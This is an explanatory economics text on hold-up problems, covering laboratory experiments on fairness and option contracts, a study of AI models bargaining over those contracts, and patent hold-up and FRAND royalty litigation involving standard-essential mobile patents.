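Refusing an unfair division protects an investor only if the refusal hurts the other side. Martin Dufwenberg, Alec Smith and Matt Van Essen tested this in 2013 with two versions of a hold-up game in which sellers could invest and buyers could then choose an unfair division. In one version, a seller who rejected that division made both sides worse off. In the other, rejecting it made the buyer better off, and no seller did so. About 90 per cent of buyers in the second version chose the unfair division. Yet 40 per cent of sellers had invested, which neither selfishness nor fear of revenge can easily explain.

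An investor who keeps control of what it has made can withhold it, so ownership matters in a way that the property-rights theory leaves out. In a 2008 experiment by Ernst Fehr, Susanne Kremhelmer and Klaus Schmidt, joint ownership performed best, although it is the worst arrangement for the workshop under that theory. Davis and Leider note that a dislike of inequality could explain this result.

Other features of the bargaining position have mattered less than theory predicts. Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004) found that people invested too little, as theory predicts, but earned more from investing than predicted, and their investment didn't respond to outside options. Sloof (2006), in *Price-setting power versus private information*, found that people invested more when they had more power to set the price. Being the only ones who knew their outside option made no difference to how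 much sellers invested, though theory predicts they would invest more.

Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2009), in *Incentive Compatible Contracts?*, asked whether a merger still helps when it produces an unfair division. They had 132 students in Konstanz play two games for euros. The first game represented two independent firms. Both players earned 5 if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the other earned 6 and the cooperator earned nothing. In the second game, one player owned the whole business and offered the other a contract. A fair contract paid the employee 5 for cooperating and 2 for not cooperating. An unfair contract paid 3 and 2, so a selfish employee should still cooperate.

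About two thirds of the owners offered the unfair contract. Around a fifth of the employees who received it refused to cooperate, giving up 1 euro to make the owner lose 3. A much larger share refused in the Melbourne experiment, where revenge was much cheaper. Even with these refusals, the pairs earned more in total than the independent players.

In the first game, 46 per cent of the students cooperated in the second move only if the other player had cooperated first, and 40 per cent never cooperated. These choices didn't predict who would refuse the unfair contract. A buyer therefore can't tell from a seller's past generosity or selfishness whether the seller will refuse an unfair offer.

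## Option contracts between people and between AI agents

A seller who can't rely on the buyer's sense of fairness can ask for an option contract, which lets the buyer purchase the unit at a fixed price. Hoppe and Schmitz tested such contracts on people, and the running example uses numbers from their experiment. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues gave the same contracts to two AI models. The models behaved much like people when the price was final, but not when the buyer could renegotiate it.

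### Four contracts for one unit

In every version of the game, the two sides first decide whether to take part, or whether to sign the contract on offer. If either declines, both earn nothing. The seller then decides whether to adapt the unit, and the buyer sees what it did.

With no contract, the buyer names the price, as in the running example. Under the fixed-price contract, the sale happens automatically at 15. Under the strict option, the buyer may buy at 15, and if it doesn't, the two can never trade. Under the renegotiable option, the buyer may buy at 15 or let the option lapse and name its own price.

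| Contract | What a selfish buyer does | Seller ends with if it adapts | Seller ends with if it doesn't | Human pairs in which the seller adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Offers 1 for either unit | −7 | 1 | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price of 15 | Has to pay 15 for either unit | 7 | 15 | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Strict option at 15 | Buys only an adapted unit | 7 | 0 | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
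| Renegotiable option at 15 | Lets the option lapse and offers 1 for either unit | −7 | 1 | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

The strict option gives the seller a reason to adapt without anyone having to prove to a court whether it did. An adapted unit is worth 22 to the buyer, who gains 7 by buying it at 15. A plain unit is worth 10, so the buyer would lose 5 by buying it and declines. The seller therefore gets paid only if it adapts.

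With a renegotiable option, the buyer can also let it lapse and make a new offer. If the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer gains 7 by using the option and 21 by letting it lapse and offering 1. The game therefore ends as it does with no contract, and the seller leaves the unit plain, as Che and Hausch's result on renegotiation would suggest.

If the option price is below 10, the buyer would take even a plain unit, so the seller would have no reason to adapt it. Above 22, the buyer wouldn't take even an adapted one. A price of 15 splits the gain equally at 7 each, but the buyer signs at 15 only because declining leaves it with nothing in this game. If it could decline and bargain later, it could get a plain unit for 1 and end with 9. The only whole prices that would then leave both sides better off with the contract are 11 and 12.

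### What people did

People came close to the prediction under the strict option. Under the renegotiable option, two thirds of the sellers adapted, which is surprising because a selfish buyer would pay them only 1. The fixed-price contract did worst, even though it set the same price of 15. Its adaptation rate counts every pair, including any pair in which somebody refused to sign, and a buyer who expects a plain unit should refuse.

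A preference for fairness can explain why some sellers invested without a contract, as in the Stockholm experiment. It less easily explains why the renegotiable option raised the investment rate by 26 percentage points. A buyer with no contract can already offer 15 if it wants to be fair, so the option gives it no new way to share the money. Yao and colleagues report Hoppe and Schmitz's argument that standard models of concern for the other side's payoff predict the same investment with or without the option.

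Sellers must have expected buyers to treat the price of 15 differently once a contract mentioned it. If a buyer pays 15 with probability q and otherwise pays 1 for any unit, adapting brings 15q + (1 − q) − 8. This exceeds the 1 for a plain unit only when 14q is more than 8, which means more than four buyers in seven must pay the 15.

### Contracts as reference points

Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract changed what each side felt it deserved. The idea comes from *Contracts as Reference Points*, where Hart and Moore (2008) argue that people judge an outcome against the outcomes their contract allowed. A party who gets less than it feels entitled to does only what the contract strictly requires, which Hart and Moore call shading. In their example, a judge can tell whether a wedding caterer served food, but not whether she skimped on the cake.

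In Hart and Moore's model, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits. For every dollar it falls short, it shades its performance until the other side has lost θ dollars, where θ is more than 0 and at most 1. A contract that fixes the price leaves nothing to feel cheated about, but the parties can't adjust it when circumstances change. A flexible contract lets them adapt better but leaves at least one side disappointed. The paper studies this trade-off rather than the protection of investment, and Hart and Moore deliberately built the model so that it doesn't need unverifiable investments.

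So their model doesn't lead directly to the laboratory result. Suppose the seller feels entitled to 15 and θ is one half. If the buyer lets the option lapse and pays 1, the seller is 14 short, and its shading costs the buyer 7. The buyer still ends with 21 − 7 = 14, twice what it would get by using the option. Since θ is never above 1, shading never costs the buyer more than the buyer saves on the price, so a buyer who cares only about money would still let the option lapse. Sellers in the experiment also couldn't shade, because they could only accept or refuse.

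If the contract did act as a reference point, it must have worked in some other way. Buyers may have felt that they owed the 15, sellers may have been angry enough to refuse prices far below it, or sellers may have expected one of these. Hoppe and Schmitz became more cautious about the reference-point explanation. In a 2009 working paper with 490 participants, they wrote that reference points can explain the finding. In the 2011 article, with 960 participants, they wrote only that the finding might be attributed to them.

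Better evidence comes from an experiment that holds the bargaining position constant. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, had a buyer and a seller agree on a price for delivery on Wednesday before they knew which day would suit the buyer. The good was worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on any other. If Wednesday turned out to be wrong, the buyer could ask to change the day and the seller could demand a markup. If the buyer refused, the Wednesday delivery went ahead at the agreed price. A buyer who cared only about money would accept any markup below 50.

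Other pairs faced the same choices and fallback payoffs, but the experimenters assigned these instead of having the pairs sign a contract. Sellers with a contract asked for markups 45 per cent lower on average, and buyers with one were more likely to refuse a markup of a given size. Both reactions would help the victim of a hold-up.

How people arrive at the contract may also matter. Hart and Moore expected the effect to depend on competition, since a competitive price gives both sides an objective measure of what they bring. Bartling and Schmidt found no sign that competition strengthened it. They also describe an experiment by Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder in which flexible contracts led to more shading than rigid ones, but not when the experimenters imposed the terms. Hoppe and Schmitz imposed the option price but let participants decline to sign, so the two findings are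 only partly comparable. In a later paper, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that the basic effect survived when people could make informal agreements or revise the contract.

### The same game between two models

Yao and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They instructed each agent to represent a company and maximise that company's profit, and gave it the full rules. Amounts were in thousands of dollars, so adapting cost $8k.

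The researchers wrote 96 scenarios from 32 lines of business. In one, a vendor can adapt a seawater treatment unit to filter collars built into an aquarium's tank walls. The researchers tripled all the numbers in half of the scenarios. Three pairs of agents played each scenario once under each contract: Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol in both roles. They also played each scenario under a fifth arrangement, which had no contract but included a sentence mentioning $15k as a commonly quoted price that bound nobody. This made 1,440 games.

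Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the strict option, and each buyer then bought it at the option price. Sellers never adapted in the 864 games played under no contract, a quoted price or a renegotiable option. One seller facing the renegotiable option expected the buyer to decline it and offer about 0 whether or not the seller adapted, and wrote, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." The buyer let the option lapse and offered $1k for the plain unit, and the seller accepted.

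Under the fixed price, every seller signed and every buyer refused. These pairs earned nothing, less than the 10 that a pair earns together by trading a plain unit without a contract.

No seller adapted under the renegotiable option, so the games couldn't show how a buyer would have treated one who did. The researchers tested this separately by telling buyer agents that the seller had adapted the unit. No buyer used the option, and none offered more than $1k for a unit worth $22k (or $66k where the numbers were tripled). The extra revenue from adapting would have covered almost none of its cost, so the sellers had judged the buyers correctly.

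To test whether the instruction to maximise profit caused this behaviour, the researchers ran 1,152 further games, half with the instruction and half without it. They also stopped asking sellers to state their expected revenue, which might have prompted them to do the calculation. Every seller still adapted under the strict option, and none did under the renegotiable option or without a contract. Buyers were no more generous in the separate test either. This evidence is limited because the agents still represented a company in a commercial negotiation, and the rules still listed every payoff in money. One of the two wordings still called those payoffs profit. The researchers did not ask the agents to be fair or describe their principals as people who cared about fairness.

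### Recall or calculation

Hold-up is a textbook topic, and both models may have learned the textbook answer, which is to invest if there is an option and not otherwise. Yao and colleagues checked for this by changing the numbers so that an option no longer justified adapting.

A strict option fails to protect the investment in adapting when its price is below the value of a plain unit, even if that price covers the cost of adapting. Suppose adapting costs the seller 8, a plain unit is worth 14 to the buyer, an adapted one is worth 42, and the option price is 10. The buyer gains 4 by buying even the plain unit, so the seller gets 10 either way and would only lose 8 by adapting. A seller who adapts whenever the price covers the cost would make the wrong choice here. All 48 pairs that faced such numbers signed, and no seller adapted. That was the right choice for the seller, but in this example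 the pair gives up 28 of added value to save 8.

In the other kind, a seller who adapts makes the sale at a loss. If adapting costs 30, a plain unit is worth 17 to the buyer, an adapted one is worth 63 and the option price is 21, the seller loses 9 by adapting. A seller who adapts whenever the buyer would refuse a plain unit would make this mistake. But the contract is worth nothing to either side, so all the Sol sellers and some of the buyers declined it. Only nine games reached the seller's decision, all with Opus as the seller, and none of those sellers adapted. Whether Sol sellers would make this mistake remains untested.

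The results show that the models weren't using some crude rules of thumb, but not how they reach their choices. A firm that wants to predict its agent may only need to know that the models' choices followed changes in the payoffs.

### When the investor names the price

A last set of tests gave the investor the power that the seller never has in these games. The buyer chooses an investment level from 0 to 3 and deals with a simple pricing program that maximises the seller's revenue. In one case, a film studio can build docks for a supplier's motion-capture equipment. Each level costs $15k, and the contract is worth $80k, $145k, $167.5k or $172.5k at levels 0 to 3 respectively.

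If the studio's agent names the price, it can pay the program $0.5k and keep the rest of the value, so it should choose level 2, where value minus cost is highest at $137.5k. If the program names the price, it takes all but $0.5k of the value at any level, so the studio should build nothing. Opus and Sol made the best choice in all 768 decisions.

Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, did as well as they could in nearly every case when the program set the price, but badly when they set it themselves. The best attainable profit averaged $137k. Luna fell short of it by $88.9k on average, mostly by offering far more than the program needed, and Haiku fell short by $31.8k. When the prompt stated the lowest price the program would accept, Luna's shortfall dropped to $37.2k and Haiku's to $5.1k. This looks like poor forecasting more than generosity, since a generous buyer would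 have had no reason to cut its offer after learning that price. A seller might profit from such a buyer, but only until someone improves the prompt or the model.

### How far the result reaches

All these games were played once. Yao and colleagues note that repeated dealing and reputation might make renegotiable contracts useful again, as they do for coal. Every game between two agents included Sol, and Opus never played against itself. Each scenario ran once under each condition, so the uniform results across 96 scenarios show that the business setting made no difference, but not what another model would do.

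The prompts also gave the agents facts that real traders have to estimate. Each agent knew what the unit was worth to the other side, that no other customer existed, and that the two would never meet again. An agent unsure whether the buyer has a better alternative might behave less predictably. The human percentages come from a separate experiment with its own participants, incentives and interface, so the comparison under the renegotiable option is only rough. Still, a gap between 67 per cent and zero is hard to attribute to the interface.

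### Other evidence on how models bargain

Some language models treat low offers much as people do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which models rejected low offers in the ultimatum game unless told to act as pure maximisers. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) gave agents the profiles of people who had answered a values survey. In its ultimatum game, proposers offered an average of 41 out of 100, close to what people offer, and responders often rejected low offers.

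A seller may not be able to count on such behaviour. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models rejected more offers in the ultimatum game after a prompt induced sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper suggests that the models may have picked this up from the many descriptions of the game in their training data. A model that repeats a familiar pattern in that game might not do so in a contract about seawater equipment, even though the seller's last decision is the same.

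Models also differ widely from each other. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), average ultimatum offers ranged from 20 to 60 per cent of the total, depending on the model. The one model with special training in reasoning rejected offers of 10 to 37 out of 100 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted 40 or more. As a seller, that model would have been well protected against low offers, provided the buyer knew it would probably reject them. Its behaviour is also evidence against the idea that better reasoning always makes a model accept whatever it can get. However, a 2024 study by Ayato Kitadai and co-authors found that agents prompted to reason harder moved closer to the theoretical solution and away from human results.

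Newer general-purpose models accept most ultimatum offers. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) gave players in the ultimatum game greedy, fair or selfless beliefs and ran each combination ten times on several recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted at least 80 per cent of offers in nearly every condition, and usually all of them. The small GPT-5.4 nano accepted as few as 30 per cent, but this happened when proposers were prompted to be selfless, so its refusals are hard to explain as a reaction to greed.

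The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) finds that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions than people are. For a seller worried about hold-up, fairness and closeness to the theory lead to opposite results, because a buyer fairer than most people would pay 15 and one closer to the theory would pay 1.

Models and people can also reach similar totals in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. In the middle version of the game, people captured 59 per cent of the possible gains and the models up to 62 per cent. People proposed trades that looked fair but were often refused, while the models proposed trades that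 gave a lot away and that other models usually accepted. In a hold-up, an agent that gives a lot away would help its partner if it were the buyer, but would badly hurt its own principal if it were the seller.

When AI agents bargain over supply contracts, the outcome depends heavily on the model's vendor and the prompt. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product. Nearly all the negotiations ended in agreement. When a model bargained against itself, buyers took 40 per cent of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen.

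That leaves sellers with 60, 50 and 30 per cent. The seller in the running example needs a bargaining share of two thirds before adapting is worthwhile, so it wouldn't adapt with any of the three if these averages carried over. They may not, because the game is different and the shares are not fixed. By far the largest influence on the split was the patience level set in each agent's prompt, which a firm can change by editing a number. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

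Contract choice seems to follow the same direction as investment. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Xianghua Wu in which one party hires another whose effort it can't verify. People who were hiring often promised a bonus and relied on trust. Language models chose enforceable incentives, and reasoning models did so even more.

### Writing terms that hold without goodwill

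A firm that sends an agent to trade usually can't tell which model the other side uses or how it is prompted, so it would be unwise to sign a renegotiable option and hope the buyer has a human sense of entitlement. Yao and colleagues recommend the strict option, priced above both the cost of adapting and the value of a plain unit, but below the value of an adapted one. They add that the parties must be able to commit to the ban on renegotiation.

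The experiment's rules banned trading after the option lapsed. Outside the experiment, both sides would still gain from such a trade, and a court will normally allow it.

A deposit could replace the ban. Suppose the buyer leaves money with a third party and forfeits it by letting the option lapse and then buying the same unit anyway. Using the option is worth 7 to the buyer, and reopening the price is worth 21 minus the deposit, so any deposit above 14 makes the buyer use the option. The third party needs to know only whether a later sale took place. The escrow arrangements for the same unit failed because they depended on a third party knowing whether the seller had adapted it.

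This arrangement is vulnerable because the buyer and the seller would both rather hide the later sale. The buyer could buy through another company, or the two could record the transaction as something else. The money also has to go to someone other than the seller, because a seller desperate for the sale would agree to give it back.

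## Patent hold-up and licensing pledges in technical standards

An option contract sets its price before the seller invests. Owners of patents on mobile-phone technology also make a promise meant to protect those who invest later, but they pledge only that their licensing terms will be fair, without naming a price. Courts in several countries now decide what price is fair, and they have reached very different figures for the same patents.

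### Why a standard locks in its users

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. While engineers are writing one, they can usually solve each problem in several ways, so the owner of one method competes with the owners of the others. Once the engineers have chosen a method, chip designers and phone makers build to the standard, and network operators put up masts for it. A phone built with a rejected method could not connect to any network.

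A phone maker that builds to a standard makes a relation-specific investment, though an unusual one. It ties itself to everyone who owns a patent on some part of the specification, including companies it has never dealt with, whereas General Motors and Fisher Body chose each other. Lawyers call a patent standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without infringing it.

A patent owner who wins in court can ask for damages, which pay for past use, or for an injunction, which orders the infringer to stop. The injunction gives the owner more leverage because it can stop sales of an entire phone, for example, even if the patent covers only a small part of it.

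### What the threat of an injunction adds

In *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007), the law professor Mark Lemley and the economist Carl Shapiro compared the royalty an owner can negotiate under the threat of an injunction with the royalty the two sides would have agreed on before the maker committed to a design. The numbers below are invented, but the reasoning follows theirs.

Suppose a maker expects to sell 10 million phones at a profit of $50 each, before royalties. Using one patented feature instead of the best free alternative accounts for $1 of that profit. Before designing the phone, the maker would pay at most $1 a phone for the feature. If the maker and the patent holder split that $1 equally, the royalty is $0.50.

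Now suppose the maker has already built the feature in, unaware of the patent, and the owner wins an injunction. A redesign costs $20 million and keeps the phone off the market long enough to lose 1 million sales, worth $50 million. The other 9 million phones lack the feature, which costs another $9 million, the only part of the loss that depends on how good the invention is. The total is $79 million, so the maker would pay up to $7.90 a phone to avoid the injunction.

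| When the two sides bargain | Most the maker would pay per phone | Royalty if they split equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the maker designs the phone | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| After, with time to redesign before the injunction takes effect | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| After, with an immediate injunction | $7.90 | $3.95 |
| After, when the patent is essential and no redesign is possible | $50.00 | $25.00 |

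Lemley and Shapiro suggested that courts could delay an injunction to give the maker time to redesign. The delay would prevent lost sales, but the maker would still pay three times what it would have paid at the start. A delay doesn't help if the patent is essential.

Hold-up is a particular problem with weak patents. Suppose this patent has a 40 per cent chance of surviving a trial. A royalty agreed in advance would then be 40 per cent of $0.50, or $0.20. A maker that goes to trial and loses will pay $3.95, so it expects to pay $1.58 and will settle for about that. It could redesign during the trial, but that would mean spending $2 a phone to guard against a defeat that probably won't happen. If the patent were sure to survive, the maker would have good reason to redesign during the trial, which would bring the royalty down to $1.50, slightly less than the weak patent earns.

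A phone also uses patents with many owners. Suppose makers sell 100 − R million phones when royalties total R dollars a phone. A single owner of all the patents would charge $50 a phone and collect $2.5 billion. Four owners who set their royalties separately would each charge $20. Royalties would then total $80, makers would sell only 20 million phones, and the owners would together collect $1.6 billion. Lemley and Shapiro call this royalty stacking, and it hurts the owners as well as the makers.

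### What prices and output show

In 2015 Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine tested the hold-up theory against American price data. If patent owners were holding up manufacturers, they reasoned, quality-adjusted prices should fall more slowly in industries that depend on essential patents than in similar industries that don't. They found that prices in the patent-dependent industries fell faster than anywhere else in the American economy. They also found no sign that progress in those industries sped up after courts made injunctions harder to get in 2006.

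Output data support the same conclusion. Galetovic studied mobile industry data for 1994 to 2013 with Kirti Gupta, an economist at Qualcomm, which earns a large income from phone patents. Over that period, the number of companies with essential patents grew from 2 to about 130, while yearly phone sales rose roughly sixtyfold. In 2018 Galetovic, Haber and Lew Zaretzki estimated that royalties were about 3.4 per cent of the value of phones sold in 2016.

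These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that royalties were stifling the industry. They are weaker evidence on whether owners charged more than their inventions were worth. Chips were quickly getting cheaper, and nobody knows how fast phone prices would have fallen with lower royalties. A maker that pays $3.95 instead of $0.50 out of a profit of $50 may still sell nearly as many phones, so the hold-up would transfer money from the maker to the patent owner with little effect on output. The owners' pledges may also have kept royalties down.

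A patent holder's demand can be far higher than the royalty a court sets. Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of products that used its essential patents on video and Wi-Fi, a royalty Microsoft estimated at more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 an American judge set the royalty at about $1.8 million a year. Motorola's demand was an opening offer, though, and Microsoft never paid it.

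### Users who delay paying

Inventors make relation-specific investments too. A company spends years on radio research, and the resulting patents are useful only to firms that follow the standard. A coal mine that isn't paid can stop delivering, but a patent owner can't stop a phone maker from using a published method without suing it, one country at a time. When a user exploits this by delaying payment, economists and lawyers call it hold-out.

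Suppose a fair royalty is $5 million a year and the maker pays nothing for ten years, until the owner sues. In England, patent owners can usually claim for only the previous six years, so the maker would pay $30 million instead of $50 million. If there were only an even chance that the owner would sue, the maker's expected bill would be $15 million. A court that awards only the ordinary royalty therefore gives the maker little reason to sign a license early.

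The threat of an injunction gives a phone maker a reason to take a license, so weakening injunctions to prevent hold-up makes hold-out easier. Hold-up and hold-out are also hard to tell apart from outside. A maker that refuses to pay $1 a phone may be stalling or refusing a price that is too high, and an observer who doesn't know the right price can't tell which.

### A pledge without a price

Standards bodies try to prevent hold-up by asking patent owners to promise to license their patents. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a French association, has developed the mobile standards from 2G to 5G. An owner that tells ETSI its patent is essential to a standard promises to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (the FRAND commitment), according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of a case discussed below, *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others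 (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*.

A patent owner has good reason to make a licensing pledge. Engineers can still choose another method while they are writing the standard, and a method that might later cost makers $25 a phone is a bad choice. By pledging, the owner gives up the chance of a very high royalty and gets a moderate one on every phone, much as the buyer in the running example gained by binding itself to pay 9.

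But the pledge doesn't define "fair". In the phone example, before the maker designed the phone, the owner would have accepted anything above zero and the maker would have paid up to $1. The pledge rules out $3.95, but it doesn't help anyone choose between $0.10 and $0.90. The usual reading is that FRAND terms are those a willing owner and a willing user would agree on, so a court has to imagine a negotiation that never took place.

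The pledge also leaves open whether the royalty should be a flat sum or a share of the phone's price, whether one licence should cover the whole world, how many past years a late user owes for, whether the owner may still seek an injunction, and which court should hear disputes. ETSI doesn't check whether the patents companies declare as essential actually are.

### Three rulings that shaped enforcement

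American courts granted an injunction almost automatically when someone infringed a valid patent, until the US Supreme Court ended the practice in *eBay v MercExchange* (2006). A patent owner now has to show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money can't make up for it, that an injunction is fair given the hardship to each side, and that the public interest wouldn't suffer. Four justices wrote separately that some firms used injunctions to bargain for exorbitant fees, and that damages might be enough when the invention is a small part of a product. An owner that has promised to license everyone finds these conditions hard to meet, because it has already said it will accept money.

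In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out how a patent owner and a user of the patent should negotiate. The owner first tells the user which patent it infringes and how. The user then says it is willing to take a FRAND licence. The owner makes a specific written offer and explains the royalty, and the user promptly accepts or makes a FRAND counter-offer. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user has to provide security for the royalties. An owner that follows this procedure can seek an injunction without abusing its market power. The court didn't define a FRAND royalty.

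In the third case, *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court became the first to hold that a national court can set the terms of a licence for patents in many countries, as RPX's *UK Court Increases Global FRAND Rate in Closely Watched Appeal* explains. UK courts can keep a user that refuses those terms out of the British market. In a companion case, Britain accounted for only about 1 per cent of the Huawei sales at issue.

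In *Optis v Apple* (2025), a judge in the English Court of Appeal explained that a user can insist on being offered a licence on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If the owner offers such a licence and the user declines it, the owner can insist on an injunction covering British sales. In principle this prevents both hold-up and hold-out, since the user never has to pay more than the court thinks fair and can't keep selling without paying. The result then depends on the rate the court sets.

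### Who counts as willing

German courts have relied more on injunctions. Their judges tend to look first at whether the user acted as if it wanted a licence, and if it didn't, they may never examine the patent owner's offer. The European Commission objected to this approach when it intervened in a dispute between VoiceAge EVS, which owns patents on a speech-coding standard, and HMD, the Finnish maker of Nokia-branded phones. It argued that courts should take the steps of *Huawei v ZTE* in order, starting with the owner's.

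In January 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that case. Mondaq's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) reports that the court endorsed the Munich I Regional Court's strict approach to willingness. The Federal Court of Justice also refused to refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, although the Commission had encouraged it to.

A strict test of whether a phone maker is willing to take a license discourages stalling, which helps patent owners against hold-out, but it also brings back part of the hold-up that the pledge was supposed to prevent. Suppose an owner asks for $3 a phone where $0.50 would be fair, and the court finds that the maker answered too slowly or with too many reservations. The maker then faces an injunction even though nobody has decided whether $3 was reasonable, and it will pay $3 if leaving the German market would cost more.

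### Three courts, one licence

In late April and early May 2026, courts in England, Germany and China ruled within two days of each other on what Samsung should pay for ZTE's essential patents. The November edition of WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) describes each court's approach.

In London, Mr Justice Meade arrived at $392 million by starting from a comparable licence that ZTE had granted to Apple in 2020. He raised its rate because ZTE had been under financial pressure from American sanctions and, by its account, had little experience of negotiating over 5G patents. He declined to use Samsung's licences with Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital, partly because the threat of injunctions had probably pushed up their prices.

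The Munich court worked from the top down, assuming without citing evidence that royalties for all the cellular patents in a phone should total 8 per cent of its price. That is $13.60 on an average price of $170. Samsung's expert estimated ZTE's share of the patents at 5.7 per cent, or about $0.77 a phone. The court then took off 30 per cent because Samsung sells so many phones and added 10 per cent for Samsung's conduct in the negotiations. This led to an upper limit of $798 million, and the court found that ZTE's undisclosed offer was FRAND.

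The judges also said they would have set $640 million themselves. The assumed 8 per cent matters a great deal. With the 3.4 per cent that Galetovic and his co-authors estimated for 2016, the same formula gives about $0.33 a phone before the adjustments.

The two courts also had different evidence. In German proceedings the claimant largely controls which documents the court sees, so the Munich judges had neither the Apple licence nor Samsung's 2021 licence with ZTE. They dismissed both anyway because they thought sanctions and inexperience had distorted them. Mr Justice Meade had treated the same facts as a reason to adjust the Apple price. He also thought that under the 2021 licence Samsung had already paid for 4G patents that ZTE later declared again for 5G, and the Munich judges disagreed.

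The third court, in Chongqing, combined the two methods. All three courts could defend their methods as readings of the word "fair", but the London and Munich figures differed by $248 million. That was far more than the cost of a lawsuit, so each company had a strong reason to get its dispute before the court whose method suited it.

### Interim licences and the fight over jurisdiction

A trial to set worldwide terms can take years, and the owner may win an injunction in Germany long before an English judge sets a price. A user facing that injunction may have to settle on the owner's terms. English courts have responded by declaring that a willing owner would grant an interim licence, with the user paying until the trial. The declaration doesn't bind a German judge, but an owner that ignores it risks a finding that it has broken its pledge.

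An interim licence is a sensible answer to both problems, since the owner gets money while it waits and the user can't be shut out of a market. Setting the amount is harder. English judges have tended to choose the midpoint between the two sides' positions, an approach that, according to WilmerHale, they developed further in a case that Warner Bros. Discovery and Paramount brought against Nokia. If the user proposes $200 million and the owner $800 million, the midpoint is $500 million. The owner could raise it to $600 million by asking for $1 billion, and the user could lower it by offering less. In the Samsung case, the Court of Appeal let any later ruling on the FRAND rate adjust the interim payment, which limits what either side gains by exaggerating.

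Foreign courts have seen English interim licences as interference, and Mondaq describes many overlapping injunctions and counter-injunctions. German courts and the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU countries, upheld orders that stopped Amazon from seeking an interim licence in England in its dispute with InterDigital. English judges issued their own orders to protect their power to set rates. They later lifted their order against Nokia, on condition that Nokia give 21 days' notice before asking a foreign court for an injunction that would affect the English case. Indian courts deal with delays in litigation by making users of the patented technology provide security while a case continues.

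In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation that might have replaced some of this with a single procedure. An EU office would have registered essential patents, checked samples of them, and given a non-binding opinion on the royalty before a case could go ahead in court. Large patent owners opposed the proposal and many manufacturers supported it. The European Parliament backed it, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The Parliament has since sued the Commission for overstepping its powers. One of the Munich chambers has published "FRAND guidelines" on how it intends to decide such cases.

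### Optis v Apple

The UK Supreme Court ruled twice in 2026 on what the pledge requires. In the first case, Tesla wanted to challenge the price charged by Avanci, which runs a patent pool that licenses many owners' patents together. Pools are a common remedy for royalty stacking because a single fee replaces many. Avanci itself had made no promise to ETSI. Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital* reports that the court still let Tesla test the pool's rates against the FRAND commitment. Otherwise owners could have avoided their pledges by selling licences through an intermediary.

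The second judgment, on 2 December, concerned Optis, a Texas company that owns patents on 4G and makes no products. It sued Apple in London in February 2019. English courts found all seven patents at issue valid, and six of them essential and infringed. Apple eventually agreed to accept whatever licence the court set, though in 2021 its lawyer had told the court that Apple might leave the British market if the terms were commercially unacceptable. Because a maker can leave the market, an English injunction can never force it to pay more for a worldwide licence than its British business is worth.

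| Year | Court | Amount | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Texas jury | $506 million | Set aside |
| 2021 | Texas jury | $300 million | Set aside |
| 2023 | High Court, London | $56.43 million | Set aside |
| 2025 | Court of Appeal, London | $502 million | Set aside |
| 2026 | Texas jury | Nothing | Open to challenge by Optis |

The Texas cases covered only American patents (Tech Times, *Apple Wins Major LTE Patent Battle as Jury Rejects Optis Wireless Claims*, 2026), so their figures aren't directly comparable with the English ones. But the two English figures are for the same worldwide licence.

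The High Court judge, Marcus Smith, rejected both sides' accounting evidence. Capacity's *Apple faces $700m patent licence bill in long-running UK patent dispute* explains that he averaged the lump sums paid under 20 earlier licences, which came to about $0.02 a phone. The Court of Appeal thought this method fatally flawed. It chose the licences most like the one Apple needed, relied heavily on one between Optis and Google, and arrived at $0.15 a phone.

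That difference of 13 cents matters because other owners could ask for royalties in proportion to their own patents. According to Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026), the Court of Appeal's rate implied a total of about $40 a device for all 4G patents. That is nearly a quarter of the price of the $170 phone in the Munich calculation. An article by two economists, discussed in Comparative Patent Remedies (2026), puts the totals implied by the other court decisions on worldwide 4G and 5G rates between $3 and $16.

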